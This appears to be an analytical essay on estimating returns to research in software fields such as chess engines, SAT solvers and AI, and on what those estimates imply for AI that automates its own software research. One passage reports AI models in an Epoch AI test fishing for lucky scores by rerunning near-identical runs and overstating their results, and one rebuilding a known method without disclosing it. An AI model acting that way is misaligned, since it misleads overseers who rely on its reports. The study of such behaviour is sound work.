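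Statistics offer little help in choosing a measure of research input. Erdil and colleagues write that one would ideally pick the input that makes the Jones law fit the data best. But often no measure predicts progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. Bloom and colleagues also had trouble measuring input. They left the falling price of artificial light out of their study because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they didn't know how to count it all.

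### Researchers follow progress

The argument so far has assumed that research input causes progress, even if economists measure that input badly, but progress also attracts researchers. Students choose fields where exciting things are happening, and companies and governments pay for research that seems to be working. If this effect is strong, growth in a field's headcount may reflect how people choose fields more than what their research achieves.

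An extreme case shows how this could affect the estimates. Suppose λ and β are both zero, so efficiency in each field grows at a constant rate regardless of the number of researchers. Suppose also that each field's headcount grows two thirds as fast as its efficiency. The growth-rate ratio would then be 1.5 in every field, even though adding researchers would achieve nothing. The table compares this hypothetical rule with the actual growth in authors.

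| Field | Efficiency growth per year | Author growth under the rule | Actual author growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| SAT solvers | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Linear programming | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The rule fits three fields well because I chose two thirds to match their ratios. It fails for SAT solvers at the published rate of progress. At the slower rate that Koch and colleagues' hardware measurements suggest, it would predict author growth of 0.10, much closer to the actual 0.08.

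Researchers probably make some difference, and the chess data give some evidence of this. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the first 80% of the Stockfish record, the version that included research input predicted the remaining 20% slightly better than a version without it. If research input had no effect, a relationship at least as strong as the one in the full record would appear only about 0.4% of the time.

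Even this result could partly reflect reverse causation. A breakthrough, such as Stockfish's adoption of a small neural network in 2020, may give developers many new changes to test. Progress would then increase the number of tests, and the fit would overstate the effect of tests on progress. The fit could also understate that effect if developers run more tests when improvements become hard to find, because high input would then coincide with slow progress.

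Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research input. A lottery that gave research grants to some fields would work, because chance would decide which fields got more researchers. A fall in the price of computers would not work, since it could speed up progress even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess but found none that both had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that progress doesn't affect input.

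## Explanation four: the records are too short

Even perfect data on research input and efficiency can give the wrong r if they cover too short a period. The growth-rate ratio equals r only in a steady state, and a field can take decades to approach that state. Until then, the ratio depends partly on how fast efficiency was growing when the record began.

The problem is most obvious when research input hardly changes. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and efficiency starts growing by 30% a year while research input grows by 1%. The growth-rate ratio over the first five years is almost 19. If input doesn't grow at all, the ratio is infinite whatever the true r is.

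### A field with a true r of one

A less extreme case is more like the published fields. Keep λ and β at 1, but let research input grow by 10% a year. The Jones law then simplifies to dA/dt = θI, so each year's research adds to efficiency in proportion to its amount. If A and I both start at 1, and efficiency starts out growing s times as fast as input, then after t years

A = 1 + s(e^(0.1t) − 1)

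In the steady state, efficiency would also grow by 10% a year. The table shows the ratio of growth rates for three starting rates. All growth rates are logarithmic.

| Length of record | Efficiency starts at 30% a year | Starts at 10% | Starts at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 50 years | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

With the fast start, efficiency rises 2.95-fold in five years while input rises 1.65-fold. That is 1.56 doublings of efficiency for 0.72 doublings of input, a ratio of 2.2. With the slow start, the same field appears to have strongly diminishing returns, even though r is the same. Even with fifty years of data, the estimates are about a fifth too high or too low.

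The errors come from research done before the record began. If a year's research adds 30% to efficiency, all the earlier research must amount to only about 3.3 years of work at the starting level. The field is young, so a few more years of research multiply the total several times. If a year's research adds only 3%, the earlier work amounts to 33 years at the starting level, and five more years add little to that total. The growth-rate ratio uses only the growth rate of yearly input, so it doesn't distinguish a young field from an old one.

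Researchers tend to measure fast-moving fields, so fast starts are probably more common than slow ones in the published estimates, and the resulting error makes r look too high.

For a reasonably long record, the size of the error is approximately

ratio − r ≈ log₂(s) / (βN)

where s is now the starting growth rate of efficiency divided by its steady-state rate, and N is the number of times research input doubled during the record. Years don't appear in the formula. Ten years are plenty if input doubles every year, but not if it doubles every ten. A small β also makes the error larger, because the field then takes longer to forget its starting point.

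Adding earlier years to a record can make the estimate worse, because it brings in more of the period when the field was far from its steady state. In the fast-starting example, the ratio is 1.5 over the full twenty years but 1.13 over the last five.

Readings from the middle of the record help much more. In the same example, the first three doublings of efficiency are complete after 2.9, 6.9 and 12.0 years. They take 3.3, 6.7 and 13.3 years' worth of research at the starting level, so each takes twice as much research as the last. As in Eth and Davidson's toy model, this means that r is 1. An economist who knew only the total gain over the twelve years would estimate r at 1.7.

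Eth and Davidson say that their own definition of r, based on all the research ever done in a field, leads to similar results. But using it requires an estimate of the research done before the record began. Comparing successive doublings avoids that estimate but requires knowing when each doubling happened.

Erdil and colleagues make the same point by counting unknowns. The Jones law has three, λ, β and θ, so determining them requires efficiency gains from at least three separate periods, and more if progress is noisy. Of the five published fields, only chess has that much data.

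### The Stockfish record

The Stockfish study has 255 efficiency readings and measures research input by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest. In each test, a proposed version of the engine plays the current version, sometimes over tens of thousands of games. Volunteers lend the computing power, and the Stockfish project reported with version 16 that the system could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

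The record contains one large jump. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that scores positions. Until then, the engine had scored them with rules that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. The network learned from the scores of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network added 93 Elo points in one test of 60,000 games and 89 in another of 40,000. By the study's conversion, 93 points make the engine 1.9 times as efficient, which is more than a year of average progress.

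Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, came a month later. It was about 130 Elo points stronger than the previous release (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*), though that gain also includes months of other improvements. The idea for the network came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so counting Fishtest tests leaves out much of the work behind it.

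Ordinary statistical models fit a jump like this badly because they treat random variation as the sum of many small shocks. Such a model assigns almost no probability to a sudden near-doubling, so fitting it to data that contain one may distort the estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a model that allows rare, large upward jumps.

Their model works roughly like a lottery. Each ticket raises efficiency by a random percentage, usually tiny but occasionally large. The number of tickets drawn per day rises with research input, in proportion to I^λ, and falls as efficiency rises, in proportion to A^(−β). Progress follows the Jones law on average, but large gains arrive at random times. Even in simulations of this model, jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon.

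The best fit has these values:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these exponents, doubling the number of tests makes efficiency grow about 31% faster at that moment, while doubling efficiency slows its growth by about 28%. The fit therefore implies a strong "stepping on toes" effect and fairly slow exhaustion of ideas.

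Erdil and colleagues estimate the standard errors by resampling the data and refitting the model 100 times. This captures the noise in the data but not the uncertainty about which model to use. They also compare several ways of adding randomness to the Jones law and warn that even small differences between them can change λ, β and r substantially. The standard error of 0.15 therefore understates the uncertainty about r.

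The evidence that tests matter at all (p = 0.004) is stronger than the evidence for the exact value of r, but including tests improved the model's predictions only a little.

Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the readings and used it to predict the rest. The version with research input did better by 2.79 nats of log probability, which means it gave the remaining readings about 16 times as high a probability. Spread over roughly 50 readings, that is an advantage of only about 6% per reading.

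They chose the 80% split so that the first part would include the 2020 jump. With an earlier split, both fitted versions would have predicted almost no jumps, and the comparison would have depended mostly on which version happened to allow for slightly larger jumps.

### A threefold gap

Stockfish's growth-rate ratio of 2.4 is almost three times the fitted r. If r is 0.825 and tests keep growing by 23% a year, efficiency can grow by only about 19% a year in the long run, whereas it grew by 55% a year over the whole record.

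Both numbers can be right if Stockfish started far above its steady-state pace and then slowed. If input and efficiency had followed smooth curves with the fitted exponents, efficiency would have doubled about every five months at the start of the record and about every two and a half years at the end. The jump in 2020 accounts for part of the gain, so the real slowdown was probably less extreme.

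The growth-rate ratio and the fitted r can be close. For the US economy they are 0.27 and 0.25, because productivity and research input both grew quite steadily. But this steadiness makes it almost impossible to estimate λ and β separately. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data therefore provide only about as much information for that purpose as three years. Stockfish's input and efficiency were much less closely correlated, which let them estimate both exponents but also makes the growth-rate ratio unreliable for Stockfish.

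### Stockfish's progress since the study

Later releases give a rough check on whether Stockfish really slowed down. In 2021, the Stockfish project reported a gain of about 80 Elo points a year over the previous five years. By the study's conversion, that is efficiency growth of 56% a year, almost exactly the average for the whole record.

Progress looks slower in the following years. Stockfish reported a gain of up to 46 points for version 17 over version 16, and up to 46 more for version 18. These gains came within about two years and seven months, based on release dates in Computer Chess Index (2026), a ranking of chess engines. The engine therefore gained at most about 36 points, or 25% in efficiency, a year.

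The index's own ratings rose even less over the same period, by 20 to 44 points, or 5 to 12% a year, depending on how much time the engines had. The fitted law's long-run rate of 19% lies between the two sets of figures. The growth-rate ratio gives a reason to expect such a slowdown only if tests also grew more slowly. If they did, a much higher r could produce the same slowdown.

By another measure, progress does not appear to have slowed at all. Stockfish's developers also said that version 17 could analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14, with roughly the same quality. A sixfold gain between July 2021 and September 2024 is 56% a year, as fast as before.

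The two measures disagree because extra computing time adds fewer Elo points to an engine that is already very strong. Between versions 14 and 17, the index's ratings rose by only 61 to 113 points. If efficiency rose sixfold, each doubling of efficiency added 24 to 44 points, compared with 99 in the study's conversion.

This could explain part of the threefold gap. If a doubling was worth many points in 2013 and few in 2023, the study's fixed conversion makes steady progress look like a slowdown, and the fitted r comes out too low.

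The sixfold figure is a loose claim from a release announcement, and it covers only one pair of versions. But all 255 readings in the study use the same conversion, so their number does not correct this error. The true r for Stockfish could be well above 0.825. If so, the record's length is less of a problem than the threefold gap suggests.

### One average rate per field

The records for the other four fields cover four to 21 years, each with a single average rate of progress. Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate than to these four because the Stockfish data are the best. If every growth-rate ratio were too high by the same factor as in chess, the corrected values would be about 0.5 for vision and linear programming, 0.6 for reinforcement learning and 1.4 for SAT solvers.

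The factor need not be the same in every field, since it depends on how each field started and how much its research input grew. The Bayesian method can't supply the missing information either, because it assumes that each field typically started near its steady-state pace, which is the point in doubt.

To see which fields are vulnerable, we can assume that each has Stockfish's fitted exponents, which give an r of about 0.82, and calculate how much its progress would have had to slow to produce the published average. The table also assumes that research input grew smoothly. It is only an illustration, because exponents based on chess tests may not apply to counts of authors.

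| Field | Length of record | Doublings of research input | Doubling time of efficiency at the start | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 10 years | 9.2 | 2 months | 15 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 years | 2.6 | 7 months | 15 months |
| SAT solvers | 21 years | 2.5 | 4 months | 5.2 years |
| Linear programming | 20 years | 2.1 | 4.8 years | 7.7 years |

For both linear programming and reinforcement learning, a true r below one is compatible with a growth-rate ratio of 1.5 or more. Linear programming would need only a mild slowdown, from about 14% growth a year to 9%. The solver study compared old programs with new ones but included none from the years between, so its data can't rule this out. Reinforcement learning would need its doubling time to lengthen from seven months to 15 within four years, which is also possible in a young field.

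Vision is harder to explain this way. For this explanation to work, efficiency would have had to double every two months in 2012. OpenAI's measurements show no sign of such a fast start, with efficiency doubling every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Vision's research input also grew so much that the starting point should matter little, though its ratio may still be wrong for other reasons.

SAT solvers would need an even larger slowdown at the published rate of progress, a doubling in efficiency every two years. The hardware measurements suggest a doubling every 4.5 years, in which case growth would only have had to fall from about 26% a year to 11%.

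The later estimate for language models also rests on an average rate. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes that software progress has been constant, but describes the evidence for this as quite weak. It suggests that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may have sped up progress.

The OpenAI data start only in late 2022, but the estimated growth in staff and computing is so fast that research input doubled about five times in three years, more than it did in linear programming over twenty years. The estimated ratio of 0.96 could still be too low. If input grew more slowly before ChatGPT's release than after it, efficiency may not have caught up with the faster growth yet.

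### Would longer records help?

A defender of the published estimates can reply that the Jones law assumes constant λ, β and θ, which is less plausible over a longer record because fields change. Stockfish's developers wrote their scoring rules by hand before 2020 and have trained neural networks since. By version 18, their training data included more than 100 billion positions scored by another engine. A test on Fishtest in 2014 and one in 2024 may not represent the same kind of research, so a single pair of exponents could describe both periods poorly.

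Linear programming shows why a longer record is both useful and risky. If we join Bixby's thousandfold speed-up between 1987 and 2001 to the ninefold gain over the next two decades, and assume that the number of authors grew by 7% a year throughout, the growth-rate ratio for the whole period is about 3.7, much further from one than the published 1.51.

But the longer record also has a reading in the middle. Erdil and colleagues show that three efficiency readings are enough to find β if λ is known. Their equation gives an r of about 1.2 for these figures if λ is 1, and about 0.7 if λ is 0.39, as in chess. The sharp slowdown after 2001 pulls the estimate well below both ratios.

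These values are unreliable. The two studies used different test problems, and the number of authors before 1998 is a guess. If Bixby's gains are exaggerated, so is the slowdown, and r is too low. Still, the values show how much one extra reading can change the estimate, even when the data on research input stay just as crude.

The two longest records, 21 years for SAT solvers and 20 for linear programming, give growth-rate ratios of 4.17 and 1.51, an almost threefold difference. Defenders can also cite this difference, because one might expect the longest records to agree best if short records were the main source of error. But the starting point could still have a large effect on both ratios, because author counts in these fields grew so slowly that research input doubled fewer times than in the other fields. Much of the difference also probably comes from the crude measurement of SAT progress.

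A stronger objection is that Stockfish is only one program. One open-source community develops it using volunteers' computers, and its largest gain came from an idea borrowed from another game. A field combines many programs and research groups, so its progress may be smoother and closer to a steady state. The threefold gap shows how wrong a growth-rate ratio can be, but we can't estimate the typical error from one case.

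Short records also do little to explain why the ratios for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming are so similar. If all three had Stockfish's exponents, vision would have had to start at about seven times its steady-state pace, reinforcement learning at three times and linear programming at 2.4 times. Such different starting paces, over such different amounts of research, would produce three ratios so close to 1.5 only by coincidence.

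## Tests that would separate the explanations

All four explanations could be partly right. To find out how much each contributes, we can look for tests for which they predict different results. The table shows the predictions for four such tests.

| Test | Plentiful ideas | Measures and statistics | Uncounted input | Short records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold experiment compute fixed | Progress continues | No prediction | Progress slows sharply | Progress continues |
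| Lengthen the record and add readings in between | r changes little | r moves away from one as the prior loses influence | r changes little | r falls in fields that started fast |
| Change the measures | r stays well above the economy's 0.3 | r depends heavily on the measure of efficiency | r depends heavily on the measure of input | r changes little |
| Add researchers | Progress speeds up | No prediction | Progress speeds up only a little | Progress speeds up |

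Some results would fit more than one explanation. If progress continued on fixed computing power, or sped up when researchers joined, that would fit both plentiful ideas and short records, so only better records can separate those two. r could fall as records lengthen because the field started fast, because it has begun to run out of ideas, or, in chess, because the record uses one fixed conversion from Elo points to computing time. If extra researchers achieved little, they might lack computing power, which is an uncounted input, or they might be duplicating each other's work, which is a low λ.

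### Holding computing power fixed

The test has to compare similar researchers who have different amounts of computing power. Watching a field whose computing power has stopped growing isn't enough, because if β is above zero, a team of constant size slows down anyway as it uses up the easier ideas.

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group innovates. They also proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better training data, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, because a shortage of computing power matters less if they do. They doubt that experiments would settle the debate. People could still use a flawed model to interpret the results, and few organisations have the computing power to train one of the largest AI systems, which is what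 testing an algorithm at that scale requires.

A smaller trial looks affordable. The closest existing study is by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It covers the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

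METR estimated that this took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Progress was very fast for roughly the first $50,000 of work, mostly because contributors imported known techniques. The remaining $200,000 of work cut training time by a further 57%, with each 1% taking a fairly steady 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Two prolific contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

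This is some evidence that software can improve a lot without much experiment compute, at least for small models. It is weaker evidence about r. If a 1% gain costs the same before and after speed doubles, β is about zero and r has no upper limit. But comparing total spending with total progress gives an r of about 0.5, because after the early phase cumulative spending rose fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, while speed rose by 1.2 doublings. That figure leaves out all research before May 2024. If the earlier research that contributors relied on was worth another $250,000, r would be about 1.7.

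METR doubts that the effort required would stay steady over a wider range, and it may not have been steady even over this one. Contributors estimated their hours for only six records. For the rest, METR used a language model to estimate the effort from the code and discussion, then multiplied the results by 1.58 because the model's estimates for those six were too low. The model's estimates also matched the contributors' poorly. If they don't distinguish hard work from easy work, they would look flat even if the work was getting harder. The contributors also said that remaining ideas had become harder to find but that their own skills and tools had improved. If so, an hour of work in 2026 was worth more than an hour in 2024, and the true β is above zero.

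At METR's figures, a randomised trial with forty researchers working 160 hours each would cost just under $1 million in wages, and each researcher should speed up training by about 10%. Half of them would get ten times as many chips as the rest. If λ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.3 in research input, the better-equipped group should progress twice as fast. If compute has no weight, the two groups should do equally well. The trial would show how much compute matters at this scale, but it couldn't measure r, because a gain of 10 or 20% is too small for ideas to become noticeably harder to find. Measuring r would require larger gains, and at METR's rate each doubling of speed would cost a team about $170,000 in labour, or more if β is above zero.

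There is also a crude real-world version of the test. Josephson points to DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained while US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek could learn from laboratories with more chips, and the innovations that helped it most work best at large scale. The comparison also leaves out the computing power DeepSeek used for experiments.

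### Rerunning old software

The best remedy for short records is to run many generations of the same kind of program on one modern machine. Most of this work has already been done for SAT solvers. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran 24 winners of solver competitions held between 1992 and 2022 on identical hardware, using competition formulas from six different years. They wanted to answer prominent researchers who had said that SAT solver performance had not had a major breakthrough in almost two decades. In a talk on the project, Biere (2023) concluded that solvers keep getting faster.

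Researchers could use these results to improve on the single, very rough rate behind the published r for SAT solvers. They would calculate how much faster each winner is than the one before, match the gains to the number of authors in each year, and fit the Jones law. *The SAT Museum POS'23 Artifact* supplies the original source code, the patches needed to run it today and the logs of every run.

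The choice of formulas would still matter. On the formulas from 2002, the 2019 winner ranks above the 2022 winner, and the 2011 winner ranks above those of 2014, 2015 and 2016, so progress seems to stall or reverse for years at a time. Developers had little reason to keep improving performance on old, easy formulas. But a solver from the 1990s may be unable to solve formulas that challenge a modern one. A researcher could compare each solver only with its near neighbours, on formulas that suit both, and multiply the gains together. Biere and colleagues note that at least 75% of the formulas in recent competitions were new, so overfitting is a smaller worry.

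Old software is also hard to find and run. When Fichte and colleagues searched for solvers and formulas from around 2000, they found that the developer of siege, a leading solver, had retired and its source code seemed to be lost. Another leading solver, BerkMin, survived only as a program that would not start on a modern operating system. Some old solvers did run but solved fewer formulas when compiled for modern 64-bit machines, which would make later progress look faster than it was.

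Linear programming needs the same test. Results from even three or four solvers released between 2001 and 2020 would show whether progress slowed, and so whether an r below one could have produced the growth-rate ratio of 1.51.

The chess record is already detailed, but the conversion from Elo points is in doubt. Every version of Stockfish is public, so a researcher could avoid the conversion by taking one version a year and measuring how much thinking time it needs to match a fixed opponent. If the 2024 version needs a fiftieth of the time that the 2014 version needs, it is 50 times as efficient. Repeating this with a weak and a strong opponent would show how far the gain depends on the level of play. If r, estimated from these gains, stayed near 0.8, we could attribute the gap between it and the growth-rate ratio of 2.4 to Stockfish's fast start. If r rose towards 2.4, the conversion probably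 caused the low estimate.

Longer records help less when input and efficiency rise together, as they did in the US economy. By the rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues used for that economy, n readings with a correlation of ρ between the two count as only n(1−ρ²) readings for separating λ from β. At a correlation of 0.9, twenty yearly readings count as about four. The most informative fields are therefore those where research effort has jumped or fallen rather than grown smoothly.

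### Using the same measures in every field

The published estimates don't use the same measures in every field. Nobody can tell how much of the agreement or disagreement between fields comes from the choice of measures until someone uses the same ones in all of them.

A test could measure research input in each field in three ways: the number of people who published on the exact task, the number who published on the wider subject, and total spending. If vision, linear programming and reinforcement learning still had nearly equal ratios on all three measures, it would be much harder to attribute the estimates to how input was measured. Authors are easy to count because publication databases cover every field. Spending is much harder to trace, and Erdil and colleagues warn that doubling spending in a large field may not double the research, since some of the money goes into higher prices for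 the same work.

Measuring efficiency requires results for easy and hard versions of each field's task. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that software gains in many fields are worth a doubling of computing power every one to two years, but that rates differ substantially with the size of the problem. If estimated returns clustered at only one problem size, the cluster would be weak evidence about ideas.

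This test would separate measurement problems from uncounted input only if researchers changed one measure at a time. If they broadened the count of authors and chose a harder task in the same study, they couldn't tell which change had affected r.

### Adding researchers

A sudden change in funding or staffing could serve as an instrument if its cause had nothing to do with the project's progress. For example, a grant programme might close, or a company might hire half of a solver's developers for other work. A researcher would then compare the project with similar ones that were unaffected. The dates of code changes are public for open-source projects, so the data exist. It would be hard to find enough cases, and to be sure that the company didn't hire the developers because their project had just succeeded or was about to stall.

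Volunteer projects may offer cleaner variation in research inputs. Holidays give volunteers more time but don't make ideas easier to find, so a burst of progress after each holiday would be good evidence that effort matters. One speedrun contributor, for example, told METR about spending three days of a Christmas break on some 30 ideas, one of which became a record. Changes in the computing power that volunteers lend to Stockfish's testing system could provide a similar test, if large donors join or leave for reasons unrelated to chess.

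AI coding tools are a much larger shock. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people working on OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Researchers could compare projects that adopted such tools early with those that adopted them late. But author counts would not include the extra effort, and early adopters may differ from late ones in many ways.

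All these designs measure the response over weeks or months, which depends on λ. They would show whether we can reject the extreme case in which researchers follow progress but cause none of it. They would provide little information about β, so they couldn't determine r.

### AI agents as experimental subjects

Research effort is easier to vary with AI agents than with people, because an agent can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point and experimenters can log everything it tries. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. The company published the agents' full working and a ledger for every run, so the record of research input includes the failures that publications leave out.

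METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the speedrun's 78th record over five days. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the results. The newer models made real gains, which grew by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled. By the end, Claude Opus 4.8 had sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only 50 to 60% of those gains came from changes worth adopting.

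Extra spending on agents caused extra progress, but with sharply diminishing returns. At METR's estimate of the human cost, $10,000 of human labor would have produced a gain of about 4%. Opus 4.8 was the better investment only for budgets below about $3,300. That threshold falls to $120 if people can achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, so it depends heavily on the uncertain estimate of human effort.

METR's explanation for these diminishing returns is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, such as better training settings, and soon use them up. People starting from the same code can still find others. A curve of one model's progress against spending therefore doesn't measure the field's r, because it reflects both how fast the field runs out of ideas and how fast that model runs out of ideas it can find.

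In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a harder test run by Epoch AI. The test was whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

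Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how good and original the results were.

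Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data did better but still didn't match the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The test gave two models one budget on one problem, so it doesn't show how their results change with effort, and r can't be calculated from it. A model could do poor research even in a field with very high returns. The result does show that thousands of dollars' worth of experiments achieve little without good ideas, which counts against the simplest version of the compute explanation, in which experiments alone set the pace. Repeating the test with 300 and 30,000 hours of chip time would give more evidence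 about returns.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) has the same limitation. Agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Chance improvements are especially likely to mislead studies that use agents to measure returns. An agent that spends twice as much can make twice as many attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Unless experimenters rerun the winning version, as METR did, extra spending will appear to produce progress even when it produces none.

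### How much five fields can show

Suppose the five fields have nothing in common, and r for each could be anything from 0.25 (about the value for the US economy) to 7 (the highest estimate for computer hardware), with every doubling within that range equally likely. How often would at least four of the five values fall within a factor of 1.9 of each other, as the published central estimates do?

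The whole range covers 4.8 doublings, and a factor of 1.9 covers 0.93, so the window takes up a share w of about 0.19. The chance that at least four of five independent values fit into some window of that size is

P = 20w³(1−w)² + 2w⁵

which comes to about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for two other spreads, one of them the prior that Erdil and colleagues used. The last column asks the same question about the growth-rate ratios, three of which lie within a factor of 1.15.

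| Spread of unrelated values | Four of five within a factor of 1.9 | Three of five within a factor of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| The published prior (90% between 0.027 and 37.5) | 2% | 1% |
| 0.25 to 7 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.5 to 4 | 29% | 10% |

How strongly the cluster suggests that the fields share something depends mostly on how much r varies between fields in general, which nobody knows. Under the middle assumption about that variation, the cluster should raise the odds by at most a factor of 11, and only if a shared r would always produce a cluster this tight. The estimates are so noisy that it often wouldn't, so the real factor is smaller.

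One team made all five estimates, using the same prior for four of them, and the factors of 1.9 and 1.15 come from looking at the results. The calculation treats the estimates as independent and the question as fixed in advance, so a coincidence is more likely than the table indicates.

Estimates from more fields would quickly help separate the explanations. If eight out of ten fell within a factor of 1.9, the chance of that result under the middle assumption would be about 0.2%. Researchers would have to choose the fields before calculating any growth rates, and include some where progress has been slow.

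## What values near one would mean for AI that improves its own software

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software, the stock of chips stays fixed, and the published estimates of r apply directly to these systems. Progress then speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below. But when r is near one, each doubling of efficiency takes only slightly less or more time than the last, so the pace changes much only after many doublings.

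### The first year

When research input is proportional to efficiency, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies that growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Since β = λ/r, this multiple equals

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling is assumed to take one month, a pace Eth and Davidson consider plausible. They estimate that AI software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two.

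| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in 3 months | Doublings in 12 months | Efficiency becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 1.15 | 2.7 | 7 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | never |
| 1.08 (linear programming) | 0.95 | 3.2 | 18 | 20 months |
| 1.44 (computer vision) | 0.81 | 4.0 | – | 5.2 months |
| 3.54 (SAT solvers) | 0.61 | – | – | 2.6 months |

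After three months, efficiency rises about sixfold with the chess value and ninefold with the linear programming value. These two paths would be hard to tell apart because software efficiency can only be measured roughly. After a year, the gains are about 160-fold and 245,000-fold. Whether the value is above or below one therefore affects long-run efficiency much more than efficiency in the first few months.

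No real program can become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall. Forethought's follow-up paper, by Davidson and Houlden, assumes that r drops by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limits of what software can do. They place those limits 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. If the distance is 11 factors of ten, an r that starts at 1.08 falls below one after efficiency rises six- or sevenfold, while an r that starts at 1.44 does so after a rise of about 2,300-fold.

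Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below one. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that again takes one month, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, and software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. They very roughly compare this to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

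The table also depends on λ. With the exponents fitted to Stockfish, where λ is only 0.39, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last instead of 15%, and the first year brings nine doublings instead of seven. A lower λ makes doubling times change more slowly on either side of the threshold.

The value of r affects forecasts of when progress would become much faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals extend below one. Averaging the exponents gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

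But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, the opposite of "stepping on toes". With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and about three years if λ were 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use.

### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

The threshold of one applies to the cost of running AI researchers, whereas the vision estimate is based on training cost and the reinforcement learning estimate on the amount of practice. A program that learns from half as much practice may cost just as much to run.

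Davidson and Houlden suggest a way to convert an r for training efficiency into an r for running efficiency. The computation needed to train a language model depends on both its size and the amount of text, while the computation needed to run it depends mainly on its size. If a better method cuts training computation to a quarter by halving both the model and the text, running computation falls only by half. If the whole saving comes from a smaller model, running computation also falls to a quarter. The r for running efficiency could therefore be anywhere from half the r for training efficiency to the same value.

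On this basis they reduce the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to reduce the compute needed to run a trained model, such as removing unneeded parameters or sending easy tasks to a smaller model.

A company could also use more efficient training to build better AI researchers instead of cheaper ones. Chan and colleagues show that the threshold stays at one if each doubling of training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could be too cautious, since even many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace an exceptional one.

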